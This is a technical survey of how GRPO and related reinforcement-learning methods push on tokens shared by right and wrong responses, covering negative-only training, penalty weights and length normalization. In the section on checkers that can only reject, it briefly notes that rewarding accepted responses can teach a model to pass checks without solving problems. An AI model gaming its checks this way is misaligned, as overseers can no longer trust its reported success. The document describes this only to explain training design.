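Suppose five of the eight responses to the egg problem begin with steps 1 and 2 in the same words, and that both right responses are among them. The mean reward of the five is 0.4 and the group's mean is 0.25, so the shared steps have an advantage of (0.4 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +0.35. Across five responses, the total push is about +1.73. The original advantages, two of +1.73 and three of −0.58, add up to the same total. The total push on the shared steps is positive despite the three failures, because responses with this opening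 did better than the rest of the group.

The theorem assumes that training pools tokens across the whole group, as later variants of GRPO do. It also assumes one update per batch, so the usual limits on how far a token's probability can move have no effect.

The opposite pushes can also add up to a net push against a sound opening. Sullivan and Koller show this with a group of six responses, in which letters stand for tokens and rewards can take values between 0 and 1.

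| Response | Text | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same opening as response 2 | 0.5 | +0.22 |
| 2 | Same opening as response 1 | 0.5 | +0.22 |
| 3 | J K L M | 1 | +1.55 |
| 4 | J K L N Q S T | 0 | −1.11 |
| 5 | J K L N Q, then a different ending | 0 | −1.11 |
| 6 | Different from the first token | 0.5 | +0.22 |

The mean reward of the group is 2.5/6 ≈ 0.42. Three responses begin with JKL, and their mean reward is 1/3 ≈ 0.33. The advantage of JKL is therefore (0.33 − 0.42)/0.376 ≈ −0.22. (The standard deviation here is calculated with the group size minus one. Using the group size, as in the earlier examples, gives −0.24.) Because three responses share the opening, the total push is three times as large, about −0.66. Response 3 has the highest reward in the group, yet the update makes its first three tokens less likely and only its last token, M, more likely.

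The example also works without partial credit. If five of eight responses share an opening, and one of those five and one of the other three succeed, the opening's mean reward is 0.2, against a group mean of 0.25. The total push on the opening is about −0.58, even though one of the group's two correct responses depends on it.

Sullivan and Koller regard this as a flaw in GRPO and propose dividing the push on each shared token by the number of responses that share it. In the six-response example, this weakens the push on JKL from −0.66 to −0.22 but leaves it negative. It also corrects the opposite problem, in which an opening with a good average gains probability faster when more responses contain it, leaving less probability for alternatives.

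Whether the negative push is a mistake depends on what the model can learn. If the model earns 0.33 on average after JKL and 0.5 after its other openings, choosing JKL less often raises its expected reward now. But the same update also makes M more likely after JKL, and N less likely. If the model learned always to continue with M, JKL would be the best opening, with a reward of 1. GRPO's push on an opening depends on its present value, not on how much that value could rise. The corrected steps in the experiment by Yang, Bai and colleagues played a similar role to M, because they made almost worthless openings useful. Sullivan and Koller tested the danger of discouraging such openings with a small model choosing paths through a tree, a task in which the lost probability can be traced.

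The theorem also applies only to openings that match token for token. If one response begins "Four boxes of 6 eggs make 24 eggs" and another begins "4 × 6 = 24", they contain the same step but share no opening. After a single difference in wording, nothing that follows counts as shared, even if the rest of the reasoning is identical. Opposite pushes on such steps can cancel only if the parameter changes from training on one wording also affect the probability of the other.

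### Tokens that move against their response's sign

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, looked for this wider kind of cancellation. They trained three Qwen models, ranging from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards and eight responses per problem. They measured the log-probability of every token in the sampled responses before and after individual GRPO updates. They called a token boosted if its log-probability rose by more than one millionth, suppressed if it fell by more than that, and stable otherwise.

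Cheng and colleagues found that the probabilities of nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage. Right and wrong responses contained similar proportions of boosted and suppressed tokens, and the probabilities changed by similar amounts. When they trained on right responses only, most of the reversals disappeared.

So the sign of a response's advantage poorly predicts whether the probability of any one of its tokens will rise or fall. This weakens the claim that training on a failed response makes all of its steps less likely, but does not on its own show that useful tokens become more likely. If the changes were unrelated to the tokens' usefulness, about half the tokens would still move against the sign of the advantage. The low threshold also means that the counts include tokens whose probability barely changed.

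### How a push on one token reaches another

To explain the reversals, Cheng and colleagues split the change in a token's log-probability into two terms. For a small update on a batch of N tokens, the change for token j is approximately

(step size / N) × [ advantage of j × ‖g_j‖² + Σ over other tokens k of (advantage of k × ⟨g_j, g_k⟩) ]

Here g_j is the gradient for token j, the change in parameters that would raise its log-probability fastest. The first term is the token's own push, which always has the sign of its response's advantage. The second, which they call coupling, combines the effects of all the other tokens in the batch. A token in a wrong response becomes more likely if coupling pushes its probability up more than its own term pushes it down.

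Calculating ⟨g_j, g_k⟩ for the whole model is expensive, so they used the same last-matrix approximation as Deng and colleagues, in which coupling depends on the similarity of the hidden states and on α, the inner product of the prediction errors. If both positions contain the same token, Cheng and colleagues give

α ≈ (1 − probability at the first position) × (1 − probability at the second position)

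α is small if the model was nearly certain of the token at either position. It is also usually close to zero for two different tokens, because the model seldom gives much probability to one where it wrote the other. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between identical tokens that the model was unsure about.

The simplified formula leaves out the probability of other tokens at both positions. For "24" in the egg problem, it gives 0.04, half the full figure of 0.08 from the previous section. The general rule about different tokens also has exceptions, such as the pair "15" and "13", for which α was −0.375. Such pairs are rare in a long text, but they occur exactly where right and wrong responses diverge.

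Cheng and colleagues and Deng and colleagues start from the same mathematics but emphasize different consequences. Deng and colleagues focus on how penalties harm right responses. By the same formula, rewards for right responses raise the likelihood of similar tokens in wrong ones. The net effect on a token depends on the balance between these rewards and penalties.

To check that coupling affects real updates, Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from an update and measured the effect on another token's log-probability. Removing randomly chosen tokens lowered it in about 50% of cases, as chance would predict. Removing tokens that were identical to the other token and that the model had predicted with low confidence lowered it in 75% of cases. When the removed tokens met only one of these conditions, the figures were 66% and 43%.

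This is good evidence that the tokens the formula picks out influence one another. However, the test used plain gradient descent rather than Adam, the optimizer common in practice. Adam rescales the gradient for each parameter, and its first step depends almost entirely on the gradient's sign, which would have hidden differences between tokens. The tokens could therefore influence one another more or less strongly under Adam.

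The last-matrix approximation is also less accurate for individual tokens than for the general pattern. When Cheng and colleagues updated only that matrix, about 70% of tokens moved in the same direction as in an update of the whole model, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The removal test is more reassuring because it gave nearly the same result with the last matrix alone (74%) as with all parameters (75%).

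### What remains after cancellation

If right and wrong responses push shared tokens in opposite directions, what remains is whatever distinguishes them. Cheng and colleagues express this with a formula for any feature of the responses, such as a particular word or step:

net push on the feature = Σ over responses of [ advantage × (strength of the feature in the response − its mean strength in the group) ]

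The net push on a feature is proportional to the covariance between the advantage and the feature's strength across the responses in a group. Subtracting the feature's mean strength doesn't change this push, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. A feature that is equally strong in every response therefore receives no net push.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the formula compares how common it is in right and wrong responses. With two right responses in eight:

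| Right responses with the feature | Wrong responses with the feature | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 | +2.31 |
| 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 | −0.58 |

In the third row, more wrong responses than right ones contain the feature, but the pushes cancel because it appears in half of each.

Cancellation also makes updates smaller and steadier. If the gradients of all responses have the same length and every pair overlaps by the same fraction c, the squared size of the combined update is 1 − c times what it would be without overlap. An overlap of 0.6 therefore reduces the squared size to 40% of its no-overlap value. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this alone would not improve learning, since a smaller update may just be a weaker one.

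A covariance can also be misleading. At a single point in a text, the model draws the next token at random, so a difference in success afterwards is an effect of that token. Coupling also combines tokens from different contexts, where a token may be correlated with failure without causing it. If the model tends to write "let me check" when a response is already likely to fail, the phrase will be more common in wrong responses, and training may push it down even if checking helps. The formula for the average push at one point avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover the coupling between points.

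Starting from the same model and batch, Cheng and colleagues made one update with all the responses and another with only the right ones. The update from right responses mostly raised the probability of formatting and template tokens, such as symbols and determiners. The full update shifted the increases towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions, which they take to carry more of the reasoning. This fits the idea that opposite pushes on text common to all responses cancel, although a word's part of speech only roughly indicates its role in an argument.

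### Whether boosted tokens help the model succeed

The most direct test in the paper compares the values of boosted and suppressed tokens. Cheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of each, from both right and wrong responses. For every token they had the model continue 256 times from just after it and 256 times from just before it, then calculated

token value = (success rate from after the token − success rate from before it) / (1 − probability of the token)

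The division is needed because some of the continuations from before the token choose it anyway. In the example with 100 responses, the sound step raised the success rate from 0.25 to 0.30 and had a probability of 0.8, so its token value is 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25. This equals the step's success rate of 0.30 minus the alternative's 0.05.

Boosted tokens had a higher average value than suppressed ones, in right and wrong responses alike. So even in failed responses, the tokens that GRPO made more likely tended to improve the model's chances of success. The difference was largest when Cheng and colleagues considered only the 40% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next. It grew with larger batches or more responses per question, as expected if cancellation depends on having enough responses to compare. Repeating the update on the same batch widened it further.

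However, the difference is only on the order of one thousandth, or about one extra success in 1,000 attempts, partly because most tokens hardly affect the result. In the sum that Li and colleagues describe, the changes in value over a whole response add up to between −1 and 1, so the average change in a 1,000-token response is at most one thousandth in either direction. A few decisive tokens can still have large effects when the average gap is small.

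Because the gap is so small, the test supports only a general tendency. Where the model succeeds about half the time, the difference between two success rates, each estimated from 256 continuations, has a standard error of about 0.04, roughly forty times the gap. The gap appears only in averages over many tokens, and many helpful tokens may still lose probability while unhelpful ones gain it. Cheng and colleagues also grouped tokens by whether their probability rose or fell, not by whether they belonged to a correct step, so the result does not establish how often the steps of a good prefix gain or lose probability.

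## The case that learning from failures alone works

Zhu and colleagues trained a model using only penalties on failed responses, and it got better. It should have gotten worse if those penalties seriously damaged sound reasoning.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions. For each problem they sampled eight responses. Positive-only training used only the correct responses, each with a weight of +1, and negative-only training used only the wrong ones, each with a weight of −1. They did not subtract a baseline, because all the responses used in such a run have the same reward and subtracting the mean would make every reward zero. They also tried a variant that uses both kinds of response but gives correct ones a weight of only +0.1. To measure pass@256, they sampled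 256 responses to each test question.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Right +0.1, wrong −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, negative-only training raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO, and left pass@256 unchanged. Positive-only training gained nearly as much at pass@1 but lost 5.7 points at pass@256, and it already trailed the untrained model at pass@4, 81.6 to 83.7. The AIME results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, since a difference of 3.3 points at pass@256 is one question. The comparison with GRPO is also slightly uneven because the GRPO runs included a penalty for drifting from the original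 model. Zhu and colleagues left this penalty out of the other runs, which worked better without it.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can write long reasoning before it answers (its "thinking mode") or skip it. Before this training, the model scored 94.5% on MATH at pass@1 with thinking switched on. Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking switched off, to see which methods would bring out an ability it already had. Negative-only training raised its MATH score to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Positive-only training did not improve the model and made it significantly worse on MATH.

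### How penalties alone could help

Zhu and colleagues give three explanations, all based on what a penalty does to the probabilities at a single token.

One reason learning from failures alone can work is that penalties barely change tokens the model already gives a high probability, because their effect on a sampled token shrinks as its probability approaches one. The model therefore keeps its grammar, notation and routine steps even if they appear in many failures. This protects much of a good prefix, but not the points where the model splits its probability between approaches, which is where penalties can most damage a sound step.

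A penalty also raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to their current values, so the model moves towards continuations that were already likely.

Finally, negative-only training stops by itself, because once the model no longer fails a question, there is nothing to penalize. Positive-only training keeps reinforcing whichever right responses the model produces, even on questions it always solves. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, stayed close to its original level under negative-only training but dropped quickly under positive-only training.

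These explanations mostly concern why negative-only training preserves variety. The rise in accuracy has a simpler cause.

### One objective in two forms

Every response is either right or wrong, so the two probabilities add up to one. Positive-only training tries to raise the probability of a right response, and negative-only training tries to lower the probability of a wrong one:

−P(wrong) = P(right) − 1

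The two objectives differ by a constant, which does not affect the gradient. So if the model samples new responses for every update, both kinds of training have the same average update. This follows from the definitions Zhu and colleagues use, although they describe the two as separate ways of learning.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, derive the same result from gradients. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all the responses a model might give. The contributions of right and wrong responses to that average therefore cancel, so pushing the right ones up and pushing the wrong ones down give the same expected update. This is a special case of the rule that a fixed baseline does not change the expected update, which *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) restates for current methods. With rewards of 1 and 0, positive-only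 training has a baseline of 0 and negative-only training has a baseline of 1.

Suppose a model chooses between a sound step A, with a probability of 0.8 and a value of 0.5, and a step B, with a probability of 0.2 and a value of 0.1. Out of 100 responses, 80 take step A and 40 of those fail, while 20 take step B and 18 of those fail. Step A therefore appears in 40 of the 58 failures, or 69%.

| Responses | Number | Push of each on A's logit | Total |
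|---|---|---|---|
| *Negative-only training* | | | |
| Step A, wrong answer | 40 | −0.20 | −8.0 |
| Step B, wrong answer | 18 | +0.80 | +14.4 |
| *Positive-only training* | | | |
| Step A, right answer | 40 | +0.20 | +8.0 |
| Step B, right answer | 2 | −0.80 | −1.6 |

Both totals are +6.4, or +0.064 per response, and step B's logit falls by the same amount. Negative-only training makes step A more likely, even though most of the responses it penalizes contain that step, because step A is less common among failures (69%) than among all responses (80%). The expected-push formula in the previous section gives the same per-response value, 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.42) = 0.064.

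### Whether blanket penalties are harmless

Zhu and colleagues' result rules out the strongest form of the complaint, that each penalty on a good prefix makes it less likely until the model can no longer reason. But it doesn't show that penalizing sound steps does no harm. Much of the success was to be expected, because negative-only training is a valid way to increase the probability of a right answer and should work to some degree as long as the noise is not too large.

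Learning from failures alone pushes step A in the right direction on average, but the noise can be large. In the example, the failures in a single group of eight responses will, by chance, push step A down overall about 28% of the time. This compares with about 11% for the successes alone and about 7% for training that uses both and subtracts the group mean.

Zhu and colleagues also compared negative-only training with an untrained model and with methods that penalize whole responses. None of their runs exempted the sound early steps of a failed response from the penalty, so their results don't rule out that a method that did would have learned faster or reached a higher final score.

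### Why the results differ at all

If the two objectives are the same, the 5.7-point gap in pass@256 must come from how real training differs from the average. Several differences could explain the gap, and no experiment has separated their effects.

Noise is the most general. Suppose the model's success rate on a question is v, and every response has a gradient of the same size. For the same average update, the expected squared size of a single response's contribution is then proportional to

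positive-only: v
negative-only: 1 − v
group mean as baseline: v × (1 − v)

At the 63% accuracy the model had on MATH before training, these come to 0.63, 0.37 and 0.23. As accuracy rises, positive-only updates get noisier and negative-only updates get less noisy. On a question the model always solves, the average positive-only update is zero, but each update still favours the responses the model happened to produce. This fits Zhu and colleagues' third explanation. It also suggests that the advantage of negative-only training depends on how easy the questions are.

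Decugis and colleagues point out that in practice failed responses are often longer, which makes their gradients larger than those of successful ones and favours a baseline below the success rate. In one of their runs, they also found that the model's internal representations of right responses were more alike than those of wrong ones. Reinforcing only successes therefore keeps moving the model in the same few directions, and they think this is why its entropy collapses.

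Repeated updates also break the equivalence. Zhu and colleagues sampled responses to 1,024 problems at a time and divided them into mini-batches of 256, so the model changed several times before it produced new responses. After the first change, the remaining responses come from an older version of the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) proves that the objective then splits into separate parts, one pulling the model towards the rewarded responses and another pushing it away from the penalized ones. A positive baseline adds a push away from everything the older model produced. The pull stops once the model reproduces the rewarded responses, but the push has no limit because the model can always move further away.

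Limiting the size of an update also restrains penalties on likely tokens but not rewards on them. In these runs, a token in a penalized response received no further push once its probability had fallen by 20%, and a token in a rewarded response received none once its probability had risen by 20%. For a token that started at 0.9, the penalty stops at 0.72, but the reward never reaches its limit because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1.

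Finally, the formulas in the paper divide each response's update by its length. Positive-only training then increases the average of reward divided by length, which favours short right responses. Negative-only training penalizes each token more in short wrong responses than in long ones. With this scaling, the two objectives no longer differ only by a constant, even if every response is new.

### Where negative-only training breaks down

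Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines noticeably if negative-only training continues for hundreds of updates. Their variant that also gives correct responses a small weight did not have this problem. They suggest that negative-only training may work best as a first stage before ordinary training.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models with a different set of mathematics problems. Their standard method was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that gives unlikely tokens in right responses more room to grow. The results depended heavily on the model:

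| Model | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with DAPO | Improved, but less than with DAPO; similar pass@32 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Accuracy fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without reasoning | No steady progress; eventually garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |

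Negative-only training clearly worked on only one model, the one Zhu and colleagues had used. The distilled model had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek's R1, and only the combination of rewards and penalties improved it consistently. Still, negative-only training did better than positive-only training on questions held back for testing, even where the model learned the training questions more slowly.

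Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to training that keeps moving probability away from likely tokens, which eventually makes irrelevant ones likely enough to appear. Decugis and colleagues describe how this could happen. When penalties outweigh rewards, the Adam optimizer raises every token the model never sampled by about the same amount, however unsuitable the token is. Stale responses may also have contributed. Tang and colleagues split each batch into 16 mini-batches, while Zhu and colleagues used four, so more of the updates in Tang and colleagues' training used responses from an older version of the model.

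*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links success to how well the model can already do the task. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 updates on either mathematics or logic puzzles. They used DAPO and left either the right or the wrong responses out of the update. SynLogic is a collection of 35 types of synthetic puzzle, and MATH500 is a 500-question subset of MATH.

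| Model and test | Before training | Both | Negative-only | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

In mathematics, training on only the correct responses or only the incorrect ones worked almost as well as training on both. On the puzzles, where both models initially scored close to zero, training on only incorrect responses didn't improve them, while training on only correct responses achieved more than half the gain from using both.

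Wu and colleagues attribute this to how well the model matches the task, which they measure by pass@k. They class Llama as a poor match for mathematics, yet negative-only training helped it slightly more than positive-only training did. Llama already solved about a third of the mathematics questions, so its success rate may be a better predictor than the match.

The equivalence of the two objectives suggests why. Take a question that the model solves 5% of the time. The gradients of all responses average to zero, and 95% of the responses are failures, so the average gradient of the failures must be one-nineteenth the size of the average gradient of the successes. Group-relative advantages give successes and failures equal total weight, so the successes supply 95% of the average update and the failures only 5%. When almost every response fails, one more failure provides very little information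 about what to do instead. Increasing the step size would not help, because the noise would grow with it.

On this account, negative-only training failed on the puzzles because the penalties carried too little information, so the failure is not evidence that they destroyed sound steps. Final scores alone would make it hard to tell these two explanations apart. Llama's drop from 0.8 to 0.0 on SynLogic is too small to show which is right, but its score on BBH, a broader set of reasoning tasks, also fell, from 38.6 to 34.2. Training on puzzles with penalties alone did some damage beyond the puzzles, whether to sound reasoning or to something more basic.

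Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the test questions before. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 40.2% of cases, and Llama did so in 17.8%. Memory could explain part of the success on mathematics. But negative-only training also helped on a set of puzzles about newly defined operations, and neither model could reproduce any of those questions. It raised Llama's score on the puzzles from 60.4 to 67.2, compared with 69.2 for positive-only training and 76.0 for both together. The success of negative-only training seems to depend more on what a model can already do than on whether it has seen the questions.

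### How much weight failures should have

Since both halves are useful, several groups have looked for the best balance between them. *AGPO* (2026) describes the variant of Zhu and colleagues as a change of rewards, from +1 and −1 to +λ and −1, where λ is 0.1. Its objective is

λ × P(right) − P(wrong) = (1 + λ) × P(right) − 1

so it too has the same average direction as ordinary training. On MATH it had the best score of all the methods at every k up to 64, though often by a few tenths of a point.

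Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of either right or wrong responses by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Only the ratio between the two weights mattered much. A high weight on right responses sped up learning on the training questions but made responses less varied, while a high weight on wrong ones had the opposite effects. Weighting right responses half as much as wrong ones gave the best results on held-out questions.

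A weight of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5 are not directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues applied theirs to raw rewards and Tang and colleagues applied theirs to group-relative advantages. Decugis and colleagues offer a common scale. For a single question, any pair of weights is equivalent to a baseline between 0 and 1, apart from an overall factor:

| Method | Equivalent baseline if 60% of responses are right | If 5% are right |
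|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | 0 | 0 |
| Group mean | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Group-relative, right responses at half weight | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Raw rewards of +0.1 and −1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Negative-only | 1 | 1 |

On fairly easy questions, both recommended settings penalize failures somewhat more than the group mean would. On hard questions, the setting Tang and colleagues prefer stays close to the group mean, while the raw rewards come close to pure punishment, under which Wu and colleagues saw no learning.

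Even so, the variant with small positive rewards beat DAPO on all three models that Tang and colleagues studied, by 0.8 to 1.2 points averaged over five benchmarks. Negative-only training had failed on two of those models, so a small reward for success was apparently enough to prevent the collapse.

Decugis and colleagues got more mixed results when they doubled the penalties while training Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems. They used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

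| Training | Programming pass@1 | Programming pass@100 | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 32.6 | 78.1 |
| Equal weights | 37.4 | 62.5 | 37.9 | 81.4 |
| Penalties doubled | 35.7 | 60.5 | 43.1 | 79.2 |

Heavier penalties seem to have helped on mathematics, which the model had not trained on, but only at pass@1. They also seem to have slightly lowered scores on new programming problems. The pass@1 scores vary by two to five points between samples, so any of these differences could be due to chance. Positive-only training was clearly worse on the programming test, at 29.4 for pass@1 and 55.8 for pass@100.

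They advise starting with equal weights on successes and failures, and penalizing failures more heavily only if entropy collapses. Too much weight on failures raised entropy so far that the model began to lose what it had learned from worked examples. In their runs, they used stronger penalties for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the 32-billion-parameter one, because they considered a smaller model's successes less worth imitating.

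*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in small artificial tasks, designed so that the best solution lay beyond any of the rewarded examples. With moderate penalties, the model beat the best result it could reach from rewards alone. With stronger penalties, it kept changing but its reward declined, and with the strongest, its performance collapsed.

Tang and colleagues then varied the weights of individual tokens, which bears more directly on sound steps. Early in training, their final method gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in right responses and very likely tokens in wrong ones. The second group must include many tokens from correct steps, since models are usually confident about routine reasoning. Although the method penalizes these tokens more heavily, it averaged 3.3 to 4.6 points more than DAPO across the three models, which is evidence against blanket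 penalties being a serious problem. However, the extra reward for unlikely tokens may account for some or all of this gain, and the extra weight fades as training goes on because keeping it for too long led to collapse.

### Checkers that can only reject

In some tasks, failures are the only results that a trainer can trust. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain errors. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. On three sets of programming problems, every rejected program was wrong, but so were between 21% and 65% of the accepted ones. When the model checked its own mathematics for errors, 95.8% of the responses it rejected were wrong, as were 46.3% of those it accepted.

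Rewarding accepted responses in such a setting can teach a model to pass the checks without solving the problem. Xu and colleagues therefore train only on rejected responses, with two safeguards. First, the penalty on a response fades as the response becomes less likely than it was under a reference model, which keeps training from pushing its probability down without limit. Second, they multiply the penalty by the share of the group that passed the check. A group in which every response failed therefore produces no update, since it gives no evidence of where the probability should go instead.

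| Model | Before training | GRPO | Right +0.1, wrong −1 | Negative-only with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9 | 48.3 | 48.8 | 52.1 |

These are average pass@16 scores over five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics. The method had the best score on every benchmark for the smaller model and on four of the five for the larger one. The exception was mathematics with the model as its own checker, where GRPO scored slightly higher. That checker caught only about one in ten wrong responses, so the method had few failures to learn from.

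Every penalty in this method still falls on the whole response, including any good prefix. The method does use successes to decide how much each failure counts, through the share of the group that passed. That share is also the size of the penalty GRPO gives a failure before dividing by the standard deviation, so Xu and colleagues have in effect kept a restrained version of the negative half of GRPO.

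## When the cancellation is incomplete in real training

Opposite pushes on a shared step cancel completely only if they are equally strong, act on the same tokens and are applied to the same version of the model. Real training often doesn't meet these conditions. Some of the resulting errors are only noise, which averages out over enough responses. Others consistently favour or penalize the same steps, so more sampling does not correct them.

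Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design Conditions for Intra-Group Learning of Sequence-Level Rewards* that common methods usually leave the cancellation incomplete. They think updates on a shared token should be interchangeable between responses, so that updates unrelated to success can offset one another. Otherwise the model's probabilities drift for reasons that have nothing to do with reward.

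### One baseline for the whole response

GRPO computes its baseline, the group's mean reward, once per question and, as Mishra and colleagues point out, uses it at every position. But the model's chance of success changes as it writes. Once a response reaches a difficult point, that baseline is too high for the steps that follow.

Suppose a group has a mean reward of 0.5, but some responses reach a hard branch where the model chooses between two equally likely steps. The better step leads to a right answer 20% of the time and the other never does, so the value before the choice is 0.1. As in earlier examples, each step is a single token and the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

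| At the branch | Chance | Advantage | Push on the better step's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better step, right answer | 0.10 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Better step, wrong answer | 0.40 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Other step, wrong answer | 0.50 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The average push on the better step is +0.05, which matches the formula 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1). But when the model takes the better step, the average push on it is −0.15. The better step gains overall only because each failure of the other step raises it by 0.25. If only one response in the group reaches the branch, the update has a 40% chance of making the better step less likely.

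A baseline of 0.1, the true value at the branch, would give the same average with less noise. The three pushes would be +0.45, −0.05 and +0.05, and their standard deviation would fall from about 0.24 to 0.14. The noise would then shrink to the size of the average push after 8 responses through the branch instead of 24. The question-wide baseline therefore triples the number of samples needed to see that the step is better, although it does not punish the step in the long run.

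Some methods make the comparison locally. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) resamples from uncertain points in a response and compares rewards only among continuations of identical text. The revised version of *Design Conditions* tries to get a similar comparison from ordinary samples by treating differences between responses as approximations of alternative decisions.

### Responses of different lengths

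The original GRPO averages the loss within each response and then across the group, while later variants average over all the group's tokens at once. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how this one-line difference in code can determine whether a model's answers become concise or rambling.

Suppose a group has one right response of 200 tokens, with an advantage of +1, and one wrong response of 800 tokens, with an advantage of −1. The table shows the net push on two kinds of text that appear in both responses.

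| Shared text | Averaging within each response | Pooling all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| An opening token, once in each response | 1/200 − 1/800 = +0.00375 | 1/1,000 − 1/1,000 = 0 |
| A word that makes up 2% of each response | 4/200 − 16/800 = 0 | 4/1,000 − 16/1,000 = −0.012 |

The second row assumes that the pushes on every occurrence of the word add up, which is true only to the extent that shared parameters link the occurrences. No choice of one weight per response can make both rows cancel, because the opening token requires equal weights for the two responses, while the recurring word requires the short response to have four times the weight of the long one.

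Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the push on a shared opening is proportional to the sum of weight × advantage over the responses that contain it. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so an opening shared by the whole group gets no net push if the weights are equal, but usually gets one if they are not. Five of the ten training methods they compare divide each response's push by its length.

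This error usually favours sound early steps. Wrong responses tend to be longer, so averaging within each response weakens their penalties on a shared opening more than it weakens the rewards from right responses, and the opening gains probability.

The error can also work against a sound approach, if success takes more writing than failure. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two approaches that each succeed half the time. With the careful approach, right responses have 800 tokens and wrong ones 200, because the model succeeds only when it checks its work. With the quick approach, the lengths are the other way round. With advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, the average weight on the careful opening is

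0.5 × 0.5/800 − 0.5 × 0.5/200 ≈ −0.0009

and the average weight on the quick opening is +0.0009. The model therefore moves towards the quick approach, although it is no more successful. Without the division by length, both averages would be zero.

Pooling tokens avoids this problem but lets long failures dominate the update. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards the pooled update is proportional to

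(mean length of right responses × their average push per token) − (mean length of wrong responses × their average push per token)

The extra weight that pooling gives to long failures has been called a bias. However, the exact policy gradient also sums one term per token, so longer responses contribute more to it as well. By that standard, pooling is the more accurate of the two rules, and the extra weight mostly adds noise.

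As evidence of the bias, Huang and colleagues report that the training loss stayed far above zero under pooling but close to zero under averaging within each response. But the response lengths alone explain this difference. In the example with 200 and 800 tokens, the pooled loss before any update would be (800 − 200)/1,000 = 0.6, whatever the responses contain. Fontana and colleagues warn that this loss does not reliably show whether a model is improving.

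*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) also tries to restore the balance, by rescaling the advantages so that they add up to zero over all tokens instead of over all responses. In the example, each token of the right response then gets four times the weight of each token of the wrong one, so the shared opening gets a net push up, as it does with averaging within each response.

Huang and colleagues propose averaging over all tokens in the right responses, averaging separately over all tokens in the wrong ones, and weighting each average by the number of responses in its set. With one response of each kind, this is the same as averaging within each response, so it does not restore cancellation on shared openings either. They tested the three rules on two Qwen models and two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per question and 500 updates. The table gives accuracy at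 the end of training, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Model and training set | Within each response | Pooled | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.46 | 33.64 | 34.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.81 | 43.60 | 46.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.72 | 32.92 | 33.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.14 | 43.49 | 46.40 |

The balanced rule had the highest final score in three of the four settings. At each run's best point, though, the three rules were within 1.4 points of each other, and the balanced rule led in only two settings. The choice of rule seems to affect how well a model keeps its gains more than how high its score peaks.

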